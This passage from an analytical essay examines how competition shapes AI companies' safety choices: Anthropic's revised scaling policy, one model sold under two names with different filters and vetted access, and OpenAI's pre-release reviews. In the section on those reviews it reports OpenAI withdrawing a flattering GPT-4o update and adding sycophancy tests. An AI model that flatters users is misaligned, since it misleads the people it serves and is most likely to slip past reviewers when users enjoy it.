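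Anthropic also had reasons besides competition. It found it unexpectedly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards without government help. It also took on some new obligations, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

In this case, then, the company's leaders knew exactly what they were giving up and explained it in public. They relied on a forecast about competitors and not on a measured loss of customers. Outsiders can't easily tell how far competition forced the decision, because a company that simply wanted more freedom could offer the same explanation. One part of the new policy could help to distinguish the two. Anthropic promises to follow stricter rules if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Like the safety certificates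 discussed earlier, the stricter rules become less of a disadvantage as more companies adopt them. If competitors did adopt them and Anthropic still held back, competition would be a poor excuse. (Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, according to Anthropic's list of versions.)

### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, compared earlier, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter filters, but only organizations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

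This is a clear case of breeding. Both variants exist, and customers who would get better results with weaker safeguards might well prefer Mythos. But its growth depends on how many organizations Anthropic approves, so it can't spread as fast as demand would allow. In the Price equation, Anthropic limits w, the fitness of the variant without strong safeguards, which makes selection against the safeguards weaker than it would be under demand alone.

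Anthropic based this decision on the harm a user might do with the model, not on the model's popularity. It also expected some loss of performance, because it had deliberately made the first Fable filters broad. Competition would show up in the approvals. If a rival offered a similar model without such safeguards, Anthropic might start approving more kinds of organizations. This would be a likely explanation if Mythos's share of use rose from one release to the next but Anthropic's vetting of customers did not improve.

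### Reviews before release

After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even if user tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was the judgment of expert testers. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

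This review is an approval step for models, and it can cause delays, like the approval step in the invoice agent. OpenAI made this decision in response to a failure and accepted that the reviews might block models that users liked. A simple version of Hendrycks's argument would predict that a company would not accept this. However, even a company that cared only about profit could find the reviews worthwhile if it feared another embarrassing release.

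OpenAI still decides whether to release a model, and it earns money from releases. Its reviews are hardest to get right when a model is like the flattering GPT-4o, because users enjoy it and reviewers can say only that something seems slightly wrong. OpenAI could make the reviews much easier to judge by publishing how many models the reviews have delayed, for how long, and whether a competitor released a similar model in the meantime.
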